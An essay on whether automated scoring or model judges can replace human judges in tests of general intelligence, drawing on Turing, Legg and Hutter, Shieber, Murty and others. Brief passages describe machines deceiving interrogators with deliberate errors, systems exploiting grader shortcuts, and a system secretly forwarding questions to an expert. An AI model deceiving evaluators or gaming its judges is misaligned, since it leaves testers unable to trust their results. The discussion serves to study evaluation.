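# Can Automated Evaluation Replace Human Judges in Tests of General Intelligence?

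## What a judge does in a test of general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide, open-ended range of problems, including ones the test-taker has not prepared for. Researchers have proposed tests of it for machines since 1950. Such a test needs a judge, meaning whoever or whatever chooses the questions, grades the answers or draws the conclusion. In the most famous proposal, the judge is a person who may ask anything. People who call an AI system generally intelligent today usually cite scores computed by a program. How well those scores measure general intelligence depends on whether a program can do all of the judge's work or only the parts that are easy to write down as rules.

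In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) credit computed scores with much of the field's progress, because researchers could compare methods by their scores on public datasets and build on whichever did better. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, the best accuracy rose almost every year after 2012. But Venkatasubramanian and colleagues also say that subjective human judgement still plays a key part in evaluating any intelligent system.

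A narrow task, such as classifying pictures, has inputs and a standard of success that someone has fixed in advance. Sorting a list of numbers is a simpler example. A few lines of code can check the result by confirming that no number is smaller than the one before it and that the output holds the same numbers as the input. The check requires no judgment, and a perfect score supports only the conclusion that the system sorts lists. General ability is harder to define because it extends beyond any list of such tasks. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, describes a general system as one that copes even with domains that were unknown when its makers built it.

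The British mathematician Alan Turing tried both sorts of test. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the philosopher Proudfoot points to an experiment in Turing's 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. A weak chess player plays an opponent in another room and tries to tell whether it is another weak player or a "paper machine", a set of rules that an operator works through by hand. The player can judge only by the chess moves. Two years later, Turing kept this arrangement but no longer restricted it to chess.

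### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game that begins with three people. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another room exchanges typed messages with them. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He substitutes this question for "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss.

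On the usual reading of the second stage, the interrogator tries to identify the computer, and the other player is a human of either sex. According to Copeland (2000), in *The Turing Test*, the interrogator's questions can be as hard and as varied as the interrogator wants, and the computer may use any trick to avoid being identified, such as denying that it is a computer or pausing before it gives a wrong answer to a multiplication problem. In his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, Copeland explains that the game with a man and a woman provides a baseline, which is how often interrogators make the wrong identification when both players are human.

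Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The standard for the test itself is still the comparison with the man-woman game, not this forecast.

In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion, Turing changed the rules of his test. A jury replaces the single interrogator, and a "considerable proportion" of its members must believe the pretence. Each jury judges many times and sometimes faces a real man. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes Turing's reason for including a real man, which is that jurors could otherwise say "It must be a machine" every time without proper thought. That answer would always be correct if the jury met only machines.

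According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, when Turing was asked in the same broadcast what a judge might ask, he answered "Anything" and added that the questions need not really be questions. He also said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred". His much more optimistic forecast of 1950 concerned an average interrogator with five minutes, who is a far weaker examiner than a jury that can press any point it likes.

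The test is general because the interrogator can ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, an addition and a chess position with a forced mate. A program could score the last two, and a builder who knew that they were coming could prepare a machine for them, but the interrogator might ask about something else. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, make the same point about IQ tests. A computer might earn a respectable score with special routines for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies, and be nearly useless at anything else. They also discuss the old objection that a machine could pass the Turing test by looking up its replies in a stored table. Such a table is logically possible. It would need only a hundred entries for a fixed list of a hundred questions, but open questions make it too large to build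 in practice.

Follow-up questions add to the difficulty. Turing imagines an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet, like those teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The second question makes sense only as a response to the first answer. In this format, called free questioning, the judge may ask anything and may base each question on earlier answers.

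### Choosing, grading and concluding

The judge in a test of general intelligence chooses the questions, grades the answers and draws the conclusion. One person may do all three jobs in a few minutes without noticing where one ends and the next begins, but each requires something different. A joke can illustrate this. A man asks a librarian whether she has any books on paranoia, and she whispers, "They're right behind you."

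A judge can choose each question in light of the system's last answer. Suppose the judge asks the system to explain the joke in which a man asks a librarian for books about paranoia and she whispers, "They're right behind you." This is perhaps a poor first question, since the joke is well known and the system may have memorised an explanation. If the system correctly explains that the librarian is pointing to a shelf, but that her words are also what a paranoid man most fears to hear, the judge might ask for a version in which the books are about amnesia. If the explanation had instead emphasised the whisper, a better second question might have been whether the joke still works when she shouts. A list of questions written a month earlier could include the amnesia request, but it could hardly include the right follow-up to every explanation a system might give.

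A judge can grade the explanation fairly easily by comparing it with a reference answer, a correct answer that someone wrote beforehand. The new joke is harder to grade. Suppose one system has the librarian reply, "Same shelf as yesterday." To get the joke, the judge must infer that the man has been in before and has forgotten. Another system offers, "They're right behind you, but you forgot", which mentions forgetting but isn't very funny. A rule that searched for the word "forgot" would wrongly rank the second reply higher.

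Whether an answer is good also depends on the purpose of the test. In Turing's sample dialogue, the machine takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. A program that checks arithmetic would mark this wrong. In the imitation game, the interrogator judges how human the answers seem, so the mistake may help the machine. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. Legg and Hutter report the common criticism that this makes the game a test of humanness rather than intelligence.

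The judge then has to draw a conclusion from the answers. Two good answers about a joke could show a grasp of double meanings, a good memory for library jokes, or an ability that would carry over to contract law. The judge must decide how many more questions to ask, in which fields, and what standard to hold the answers to. A program can average the grades, but concluding from the average that the system is generally intelligent takes a separate judgment.

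Philosophers disagree about what that last step amounts to, and the disagreement affects whether it could be automated. Proudfoot points out that in 1948 Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", meaning that whether we apply it depends as much on the observer's state of mind and training as on the object observed. On her reading, the interrogator's response partly determines whether the machine thinks, so replacing human judges would change what is being tested. James Moor, whom she opposes, treats a pass as good evidence about what goes on inside the machine. If Moor is right, a human interrogator is only one possible way to gather that evidence, and a better one could replace it. Proudfoot has the stronger case about what Turing meant in 1948, but most proposals for automatic tests rest on something closer to Moor's view, since they treat intelligence as a property that a system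 has regardless of who observes it.

### People, programs and models as judges

A person can attempt all three jobs. An automatic checker is a program that does only the grading, scoring an answer by a fixed rule such as an exact match, a unit test or a proof check. A model judge is a language model asked to grade or compare answers, a practice often called LLM-as-a-judge. In a typical benchmark, people write the questions in advance, a checker or a model grades the answers, and people decide what the total means.

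Fixed rules can grade computer code, within limits. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe two ways to grade a program written by a system. One compares its text or structure with a reference program. This is quick, but a correct answer may score badly because two programs can do the same job and look nothing alike, a problem they call program aliasing. The other runs the program on unit tests, which are small trials with known results. This accepts any program that passes, however it is written, but someone has to write the tests and a computer has to run the code.

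They chose comparison with a reference for their own test, and they reduced aliasing by making systems write in a restricted language, which makes the grading reliable because it leaves few ways to express a solution. That restriction may be acceptable for data-processing tasks, but it would defeat the purpose of asking for a joke, because the judge wants to see what the system comes up with.

A model judge can assess free-form answers without a rule for each case, but its verdicts may be wrong. Anyone who uses one has to check its verdicts against a ground truth, which is the set of verdicts the tester treats as correct. For open-ended answers, establishing that ground truth usually still requires human judges.

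### Objective and open-ended at once

Researchers wanted to test intelligence without relying on human opinion before language models existed. Legg and Hutter surveyed the tests that others had proposed and rated them against twelve criteria.

| Criterion | What it demands of a test |
|---|---|
| Valid | It captures intelligence and not some related quantity |
| Informative | It yields a number, or a set of numbers |
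| Wide range | It covers low intelligence up to superintelligence |
| General | It applies to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm |
| Dynamic | It takes direct account of learning and adaptation over time |
| Unbiased | It favours no culture or species |
| Fundamental | It needs no revision as technology and knowledge change |
| Formal | It has a precise definition, ideally a mathematical one |
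| Objective | It does not appeal to subjective assessments such as human judges' opinions |
| Fully defined | It leaves no part unspecified |
| Universal | It does not centre on human beings |
| Practical | It runs quickly and automatically |

Requiring a test to be objective rules out Turing's human interrogator, and so does requiring it to be fast and automated. Legg and Hutter distrusted judges because the result of a Turing test depends on who judges it, and at least one judge mistook a human for a machine because the person knew so much about Shakespeare.

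None of the twelve explicitly requires open questions. That requirement follows from validity. McPherson argues that general intelligence requires adapting to unforeseen environments, so success at one known task cannot reveal it. Validity then starts to conflict with objectivity, because an objective rule must exist before the answer is given, and an open question invites answers that the rule's author never thought of.

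Legg and Hutter's own proposal satisfies both on paper. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. An environment is a simulated world that returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. V is the total reward that the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment, so a world whose program is one bit longer counts half as much. Nobody's opinion enters at any point. The weights do the work of choosing questions, the rewards do the grading, and the sum takes the place of a conclusion. Unfortunately K is incomputable, which means that no program can work it out in general, and a real test would need a substitute for it.

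The C-Test of José Hernández-Orallo uses such a substitute, a computable measure of complexity. Its questions resemble the sequence puzzles in IQ tests, and each is built so that one explanation of the pattern is clearly simpler than the rest, which makes the answer unambiguous. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had produced a usable test. They also objected that its problems are static, whereas an agent in the real world must choose actions that affect what happens next. Like the restricted programming language, the C-Test gains objectivity by limiting what can be tested.

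McPherson applied the same twelve criteria in 2021 and argued firmly against human judges. He criticized pass-or-fail proposals such as the Lovelace test, in which a machine must produce things that its makers cannot explain, and tests built on everyday tasks like making coffee. He objected that judges cost money, work many orders of magnitude more slowly than an automatic system, and make results hard to replicate because they are subjective. These objections apply equally to the Turing test, though he did not name it. He preferred benchmarks with a formal scoring rule, which he said need no human supervision.

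McPherson gives no figures for cost or speed, but few people would dispute that automated evaluation is cheaper and faster. His claim about supervision is weaker, because a benchmark's creators still supervise the test in advance by choosing its tasks and scoring method. His remaining complaint is that tests with human judges rely on human oversight and "hence they cannot be automated", which follows only if no one but a person could oversee them.

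## The argument that a judge needs the ability it tests

McPherson's complaints about human judges concern cost, speed and consistency, not whether a machine could do the judging instead. According to one argument, a machine could do it only if it were already generally intelligent. The numbered version below is a reconstruction, not any single author's wording, and the writers who come closest to it accept some parts and reject others.

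1. General ability shows in answers to questions that nobody listed in advance.
2. To grade such answers, a judge has to understand them, whatever they are about.
3. Anyone or anything with that much understanding is itself generally intelligent.
4. So the judge in a test of general intelligence is either a person or a machine that already has the ability.

### Questions that nobody listed

A system's makers can prepare it for open questions as well as for a fixed list. *General intelligence test*, a forum post, says that passing the Turing test would not be definitive evidence of general intelligence if the makers had optimised the system for that test.

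*Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) gives an example of an unexpected question exposing a weakness in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Human judges could tell the model's news articles from human work only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. But when someone asked it who was president of the United States in 1600, it answered that Queen Elizabeth I was. The judges could only read the articles they were given, while the questioner could choose a question to probe for weaknesses. Once such a question is public, it loses its value because later models can learn the answer.

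Some philosophers doubt that answers alone can show intelligence, however good the questions. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argues that intelligence depends partly on the internal processing behind the behaviour. If he is right, a judge may have to look inside the system as well as question it.

The argument has a gap between its first two steps, because a question has to be new to the system but need not be new to the judge. A program can generate a rule, use it to produce a series such as "abbcccdddde", and prompt the system for the next letter. Nobody has seen the question before, yet the program already has the answer, another "e", because it generated the rule. Hernández-Orallo relies on this when he suggests that an evaluator could generate its test material at random and need not be more capable than the system it tests. But that program will only produce questions about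 letter series. Someone chose that family of questions in advance, and a builder who found out about it could prepare a system for the whole family. General ability extends to families of questions that the program's author never considered.

### How much a judge has to understand

A person can recognise a good musician without being able to play. Hernández-Orallo gives this example when he discusses the cognitive-judge problem, his name for overlooking the mental effort it can take to produce questions and verify answers, as distinct from solving the questions. If judging a performance is easier than giving one, the judge doesn't need the performer's skill.

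Mathematicians recently checked a solution that nobody in their field had managed to find. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), a 23-year-old amateur named Liam Price used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, which had been open for sixty years. The AI supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians then verified it.

Both examples show that someone can judge an answer without being able to produce it, but not that they can judge it without understanding it. The listener has presumably heard a lot of music, and the mathematicians knew the subject well. A listener who had never heard music would be a poor judge of a violinist, and most people could not have checked the proof.

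A judge might also give correct verdicts without understanding the answers, by relying on a feature that good answers usually have. If better essays at a school tend to be longer, a program that counts words will agree with the teachers more often than chance, at least until the pupils learn how it works. Hernández-Orallo compares AI systems that succeed through such shortcuts to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him. In a test of general intelligence, a judge that relies on shortcuts is a serious weakness, because developers have a strong incentive to train a system on whatever the judge rewards. The claim that grading requires understanding is therefore most convincing when the system being tested has had a chance to adapt to its judge.

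The forum post *A Generally Intelligent Game* says that a sufficient test for general intelligence "becomes generally intelligent itself", which is close to saying that a judge with enough understanding must be generally intelligent. One reason to agree is that a perfect grader could, in principle, also produce answers by grading every possible string of letters and keeping the best. But there are 27^100, or about 10^143, strings of a hundred characters made from 26 letters and a space, so the grader would never finish. If general intelligence means doing well in a reasonable time, a good grader could lack it.

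A panel of narrow judges is another possible exception. A chemist, a lawyer and a comedian could each grade answers in their own field, and a program could grade arithmetic, so no member would need to understand everything. Someone would still have to decide who grades a question that spans several fields, such as the legal risks of a joke about explosives, and some questions might suit none of the judges. The panel works well as long as the questions stay within its members' fields, but a test of general intelligence is supposed to avoid that restriction. The step from understanding to general intelligence is the weakest in the argument, and it holds best for a single judge who has to grade any question.

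### Ability relative to an evaluator

In its strong form, the argument claims that a judge must be at least as able as the system it tests. The Erdős proof counts against this, at least for problems where a good answer is easier to recognise than to find. The weak form claims only that a judge cannot tell real ability from an imitation whose flaws it cannot detect. This is nearly true by definition, but it matters in practice. As Hernández-Orallo points out, when an imitator fools a judge, the imitator may be good, the judge may be bad, or both.

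*Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) turns the weak claim into a definition. The definition is based on pseudorandomness, the study of sequences that look random to an observer with limited means. In the paper's example, Tessa tosses a coin and Obi calls heads or tails to decide who goes first in a game. The toss is fair if Obi has only his eyes. If he has sensors that measure the start of the toss and a computer that can work out the landing in a millisecond, he can easily call it correctly. Whether the same coin is random enough therefore depends on what the observer can measure and compute.

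To carry this over to intelligence, Murty and colleagues start with a capability, μ, which is a probability distribution over questions and acceptable answers. It serves as the ideal that a model, g, tries to match. An evaluator, e, asks questions over several rounds without seeing inside the answerer, and may choose each question in light of earlier answers. At the end it accepts the answerer as the real capability or rejects it. The evaluator's power to tell the two apart is

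dist_e(g, μ) = |Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]|

where Pr means probability. If the result is no greater than a chosen threshold ε, the evaluator cannot distinguish the model from the real thing to that degree.

Suppose the capability is explaining jokes and ε is 0.05. One evaluator asks only about famous jokes. It accepts the ideal answerer's explanations 98 per cent of the time and the model's 95 per cent. The difference is 0.03, so the model passes. A second evaluator asks about jokes it has just made up. It accepts the ideal answerer's explanations 98 per cent of the time but the model's only 60 per cent. The difference is 0.38, so the model fails.

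The full definition is about something that learns, because Murty and colleagues regard intelligence as the ability to acquire various capabilities, not the possession of one. A learner receives m sample questions and answers from a capability and produces a model. A second learner receives n different samples and produces an evaluator aimed at that capability. The first learner is pseudointelligent, relative to a class of evaluators and a class of capabilities, if for every capability μ in the class

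Pr[dist_e(g, μ) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the permitted chance of failure. The condition must hold for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, and the numbers of samples may depend on both. This means that the evaluator will very probably be unable to distinguish the resulting model from the ideal, whichever capability from the class the two learners train on.

On this view, a claim of intelligence is therefore incomplete until it specifies the evaluator and the capabilities. Murty and colleagues also want developers who put more resources into a model to put more into its evaluation, such as sample answers and computing power. They reject self-evaluation as support for a claim of intelligence when the evaluator comes directly from the trained model. An evaluator that accepts any answer it would have given itself will accept every answer from an exact copy of itself, including the wrong ones.

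The definition does not settle the strong claim, because Murty and colleagues leave it to future work to prove how many samples an evaluator needs compared with the model. Their framework therefore doesn't establish how able a judge must be. They also assume a supply of acceptable answers to learn from. People can often provide those answers for a single skill, but for general intelligence someone must first decide which capabilities to include. Murty and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence, unlike randomness, has no standard mathematical definition.

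### Closeness between judge and system

A judge can differ from the system it tests in kind as well as in ability. Dolgikh's preprint *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025) argues that a difference in kind limits what the judge can learn about the system.

The argument assumes that generality means uniform success across everything the system can sense, so a system that does brilliantly in one region and badly in the rest is not very general. It also assumes that an assessment is efficient if the judge does not have to fully and independently resample the system's environment and responses. Under these assumptions, Dolgikh concludes that a judge cannot rank a system's intelligence both accurately and efficiently without a strong cognitive association with the system.

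A robot might find its way by radio signals that people cannot perceive. A human judge would have little idea which places are difficult for it, and so could not choose a few revealing trials. The judge could still test it accurately, but slowly, by sending it to thousands of places and counting the collisions. Dolgikh's conclusion does not rule out this method. The result concerns how much work it takes to judge a very different system, and doesn't show that judging one is impossible.

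*Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026), a preprint with a similar thesis, describes confidence and accuracy falling gradually as the evaluator and the system diverge, until the evaluator can no longer reliably work out the system's general intelligence from the interactions it has access to. It has not been peer reviewed either.

How much this matters now depends on how far AI systems have diverged from people. According to *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a post about another of Dolgikh's papers, most of the divergence will come later, when systems explore and adapt on their own. The post describes current models as limited by the data that people gave them, which seems to leave them fairly close to human judges. If the divergence comes, Dolgikh's argument will favour machine judges, because a machine with senses and habits of thought similar to the tested system's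 would be closer to it than any person.

A judge's similarity to the system being tested may also mislead the judge. Watt (1996), in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, argues that people bring to the Turing test a "naive psychology", an evolved ability to predict and understand others. In a passage that Hernández-Orallo quotes, Watt adds that people credit others with minds in proportion to how similar those others are to themselves. A human judge may therefore be too generous to a machine that chats pleasantly and too harsh on one that reasons well but oddly. This is compatible with Dolgikh's thesis, since a judge who resembles the system could both understand more of what it does and be quicker to give it credit.

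### When the judge takes the test

Watt responded with an inverted Turing test, in which the machine being tested acts as the judge. It counts as intelligent if it can tell humans from machines. Watt wanted to study how observers attribute minds, and the inversion makes that process visible. Hernández-Orallo describes Watt's test as the first proposal for a Turing test with a machine as judge. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, also have a machine judge, but they don't test the judge.

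Watt's criterion is related to the claim that a good enough judge must be generally intelligent. Hernández-Orallo disagrees with the criterion because he thinks judging well is not sufficient for intelligence. He points to machine-learning systems that estimate people's personality or even IQ from their behaviour on social networks, in his view much better than people can. This task seems to need insight into other minds, yet nobody would call those systems generally intelligent. He recommends looking for non-intelligent machine judges that can tell humans from machines.

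Hernández-Orallo's objection works well against Watt, because telling humans from machines can be a narrow task. A program might do it from spelling mistakes or the time between keystrokes. The objection is weaker against the argument about grading, because recognising a machine by its typing would not help a program judge whether the machine's legal advice was sound. To refute the claim that open-ended grading takes general intelligence, he would need a judge that can grade answers on any subject but is otherwise incapable, and the social-network systems are nothing like that. He lists as open questions whether a system that does not think can reliably determine whether another one does, and how much intelligence it takes to test intelligence.

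*Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, distinguishes several ways a test of intelligence might depend on intelligent agents. An intelligent interrogator may make the test much more efficient, even if evaluation is possible without one. If intelligence is partly social, intelligent agents may also have to appear within the test as partners or opponents. Or the systems could play against each other and be scored on the results. Only the first of these concerns the judge's own intelligence, and there it affects only the test's speed. But the paper also ranks interrogating as the most demanding role in its version of the game, above predicting and imitating. An interrogator may have to model each player to choose the next question.

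### An able judge need not be human

Even if every step of the argument is correct, it gives no reason to prefer a person to an equally able machine. People have been the obvious judges because, for most of the history of these tests, only they could follow a conversation on any subject.

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, proposes a test that compares two AI systems, A and B, without a human judge. A copy of B holds a conversation and must guess whether the other party is another copy of B or A pretending to be B, with even odds of each. If B guesses correctly with probability at most 1/2 + ε, A ranks at least as high as B, because A can do whatever B can do, as far as B can tell. A may be much more capable than B, so this test does not require the judge to match the ability of the system it tests.

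The judge does have to be competent, however. If B always guesses at random, it will be right half the time, and every system will rank at least as high as B, even one that types only full stops. Mitropolsky acknowledges that the comparison holds only to the extent that B can evaluate, and his reasoning assumes a basically competent agent. The test can also fail a highly intelligent imitator if all copies of B share a private code word that the imitator does not know. Mitropolsky has proved that the rankings are consistent (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C) only for a special class of agents and a modified test, and he describes the proof as slightly informal.

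### Who tests the judge?

If a machine may judge because it has general intelligence, someone has to establish that it does. According to the argument, this requires a judge with general intelligence. If that judge is also a machine, someone has to test it too, and so on without end. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recall that Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction, used to say that a test also tests the tester.

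In practice the regress usually stops with people. Testers compare the machine's verdicts with those of human judges, whom nobody asks to prove that they are generally intelligent. This is reasonable, but by the standard of Murty and colleagues it certifies the machine only relative to those people. And if the machine becomes the better judge, testers will still count its disagreements with the people as its errors.

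Another approach is to give the judge cases whose correct verdict the tester already knows. Turing's 1952 juries faced such a case whenever the player was a real man. A tester can also take a sound answer, introduce an error, and see whether the judge notices. The tester doesn't need to be more capable than the judge to do this, but the test shows only whether the judge catches the kinds of error the tester thought to plant.

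Hernández-Orallo and colleagues try to do without people altogether. They start with a large population of simple programs, which play matching pennies against each other. In this game both players show heads or tails. One wins if the two match, and the other wins if they differ, so each tries to predict the opponent without being predictable. After each round of games, every program gets a new weight in proportion to

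r × (old weight) + (1 − r) × (average score)

where r, a number between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the weights change. Programs with higher weights are more likely to appear as opponents in the next round. Over many rounds the opposition should become more intelligent, and the programs can take turns as interrogators too. No judge has to certify the first generation, since anyone can see whether two coins match.

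The proposal's inventors point out some of its problems. They think the full procedure requires too much computation and suggest a rating system like the one for chess players. Even simple programs can produce inconsistent rankings. In one of their examples, the second program beats the first and the first beats the third, but the second and third draw. A player that chooses at random will also win about half its games in the long run without any intelligence, and matching pennies tests only one skill.

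The forum post *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* offers a more open-ended version, "adversarial psychometrics". Each system proposes questions and scores well if they separate the more capable members of a group from the less capable. The method is meant to keep working beyond human ability and to need no adjudicator. But disagreement between systems on a question does not by itself show which of them are right. The post also requires the scores to correlate with performance on existing benchmarks, most of which were written by people.

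## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

Checking an answer can take much less skill than finding one, as with the Erdős proof. Finding the two prime factors of 8051 takes a person some trial and error, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, which a pocket calculator can do. If enough of the tasks that test general intelligence had answers this easy to check, simple programs could do most of the grading, and the question of who tests the judge would rarely come up.

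### Producing, solving and verifying

The cognitive-judge problem that Hernández-Orallo describes arises because producing a question, solving it and verifying the answer are separate tasks, and any of them can be the hardest. Computer scientists already distinguish solving from verifying. A program can quickly verify a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP, but if the conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, then for some of these problems no program can always find a solution quickly.

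Designing a small but difficult maze for a robot takes thought, and so does solving it, but checking the solution only requires seeing whether the robot got out. In mathematics, coming up with a conjecture worth proving and then finding the proof usually takes more effort than checking the proof. The same is true of a test of how well a system screens for cancer. Choosing a borderline patient and predicting whether she will develop cancer both require expertise, but five years later anyone can look up whether she did. Because the outcome doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion, the test could show that a system predicts better than every doctor.

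It is easy to pick a poem for a translation test but hard to judge the result. The judge has to read both languages well and notice what the translation has lost, which may take nearly as much skill as translating. Hernández-Orallo gives image captions and facial composites, the portraits that police assemble from a witness's description, as other examples. A composite is hard to verify even with a photograph of the person to compare it with. Sometimes setting the task and judging the answer are both hard, as when a tester writes the opening of a poem and asks a language model to finish it.

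How hard an answer is to verify also depends on the claim being checked. A driver can quickly see that a route leads to the right town, but to verify that it is the shortest, she would have to rule out the alternatives, which is most of the work of finding the shortest route.

For route planning, Hernández-Orallo suggests replacing the experts who score each route with a program that measures how close the route comes to the optimum. This works because people agree on what the optimum is. They have no agreed measure for the translated poem, so a machine judge would have to learn from people what a good translation is.

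### How a weak verifier can test a strong prover

A judge can sometimes verify that someone else has solved a problem, even if the judge could never solve it. Computer scientists study this through interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. A verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who may have far more, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim with a small, known chance of error.

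Shieber regards the Turing test as something like an interactive proof, and he explains interactive proofs with an example about graphs. A graph is a set of dots, some of which have lines between them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, but no renaming turns one into the other, so they are not isomorphic. Telling whether two graphs are isomorphic is easy with six dots but can be very hard with thousands, and nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to be quick for every pair.

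Suppose a prover claims that two enormous graphs, G0 and G1, are not isomorphic. The verifier can test this claim even though she can't work out the answer herself.

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose G0 or G1.
2. She renames the dots of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover replies with the graph that it came from, "0" or "1".
4. She compares the reply with her coin toss.

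If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover who can tell them apart will answer correctly every time. If they are isomorphic, the renamed graph could equally well have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A false claim therefore survives one round with probability 1/2 and k rounds with probability 1/2^k. For 20 rounds, that probability is 1 in 1,048,576.

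The verifier has only tossed coins, renamed dots and compared answers, yet she has tested an ability she lacks. This refutes the strong form of the argument, at least for this problem. It also avoids the regress of judges, since nobody needs another judge to confirm that two numbers match. Interactive proofs later inspired proposals in which two AI models debate in front of a weaker judge.

The method works because the verifier knows the answer before she asks the question, and the question doesn't reveal it. If the prover learns the results of the coin tosses, the test is worthless. Shieber points out that an onlooker has much less reason to be convinced than the verifier, because a verifier and prover who agreed on the tosses beforehand could produce an equally convincing record. He compares this to a "cooked demo", in which the questioner sticks to topics that the developers have prepared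 the system to handle. For the same reason, a published transcript of a brilliant conversation is weak evidence of intelligence.

A prover can also cheat by passing the questions to someone else. Shieber borrows an example from Ned Block, in which a man plays chess against two grandmasters at once. He copies each one's moves in his game against the other, and seems to be a genius although he chooses none of the moves himself. An AI system that secretly forwarded questions to an expert would look just as impressive, so a tester has to control what the system can contact during the test.

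CAPTCHAs use a similar trick. In the familiar version, a program chooses some letters and distorts them into a picture, and the visitor has to type them. The program has the correct answer because it chose the letters, though it may be unable to read the picture. Hernández-Orallo calls this a reverse Turing test and notes that it is fully automated, since it doesn't need a human for comparison.

But Hernández-Orallo describes CAPTCHAs as trivial for people and challenging for the best AI of the day, so they may stop working as AI improves. The graph test doesn't have this problem, because no improvement would let a prover distinguish two graphs that are the same. Both tests are also narrow. To test legal advice the same way, a program would have to start with sound advice and somehow hide it in a question.

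### Block's machine and Shieber's reply

Shieber mainly wanted to answer Block, who argues against the Turing test using the old objection about a stored table of replies. In Block's version, the table covers every possible conversation of up to an hour and contains the replies his fictional Aunt Bertha would have given. Block concludes that passing the test can't be enough for intelligence, because the only intelligence the machine shows is Aunt Bertha's.

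Block needs the table only to be logically possible, so it doesn't matter to him that nobody could build it. He considers requiring that the machine not depend on exponentially large storage, but in his view this gives up on a purely behavioural test, because the requirement concerns what is inside the machine. Shieber accepts that the table is logically possible but argues that questions alone can still rule it out, if the judge tolerates a tiny chance of error and makes a weak assumption about physics.

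The first part of his reply is about sampling. If someone throws a hundred darts at random at a board with a red patch, and 75 hit the patch, the patch is very unlikely to cover less than half the board. Shieber treats each question as a dart, the board as the set of all possible questions, and the patch as the set that the system would answer sensibly. He says that a system has a general capacity if the patch covers more than half the board. The tester wants to know how likely a system without this capacity is to score above 75 per cent.

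Take a system that answers exactly half of all questions sensibly, and draw k questions at random. On average it will get k/2 of them wrong. To score above 75 per cent it must get fewer than k/4 wrong, which is less than half the expected number. A standard result called the Chernoff bound limits how often a count of independent random events falls so far below its average. If the average is μ, the chance of a count below (1 − δ)μ is less than

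e^(−μδ²/2)

In this case μ = k/2 and δ = 1/2, so

Pr[score above 75%] < e^(−(k/2)·(1/2)²/2) = e^(−k/16)

A system that answers fewer than half of all questions sensibly has an even smaller chance, so the bound covers it too. The bound is about 1 in 520 with 100 questions and about 1 in 140 million with 300. (Shieber's paper gives 1 in 10^10 for 300 questions, but this doesn't follow from his formula.) The exact chance with 100 questions is about 1 in 11 million, well below the bound.

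Shieber's method also works for standards higher than half of all questions, but the tester must ask more questions. If a general capacity means answering 80 per cent of all questions sensibly, and the pass mark is 85 per cent, the bound becomes e^(−k/160), and the tester needs ten times as many questions for the same assurance. An able system will also rarely fail the test. If people respond sensibly to 99 per cent of possible questions, a person will almost never score below 75 per cent on a large sample.

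The second part of the reply is about storage. A table can only give the answers that someone has put into it, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber takes English to carry about one bit of information per character, so each extra character doubles the number of plausible texts. He calculates that the observable universe could store fewer than 10^200 bits. There are more plausible texts than that with a length of about 670 characters, or 140 words, which would take less than a minute to say at a normal speaking rate. Even if his estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the plausible texts of about 800 words would outnumber the bits available.

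A good score on random conversations makes it very likely that the system could handle at least half of all conversations of that length, and no lookup table that fits in the universe could do that. A system that passes must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Shieber concludes that Block's objection fails, but he doesn't claim to have proved that the system is intelligent, and he accepts that another objection might succeed.

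### What the bound takes for granted

Shieber's bound assumes that the tester draws questions uniformly and independently from the whole space. A program can do this for a function on numbers, but nobody knows how to do it for "all possible questions". A program that strings characters together at random produces gibberish, and people ask whatever occurs to them, which is far from a random sample.

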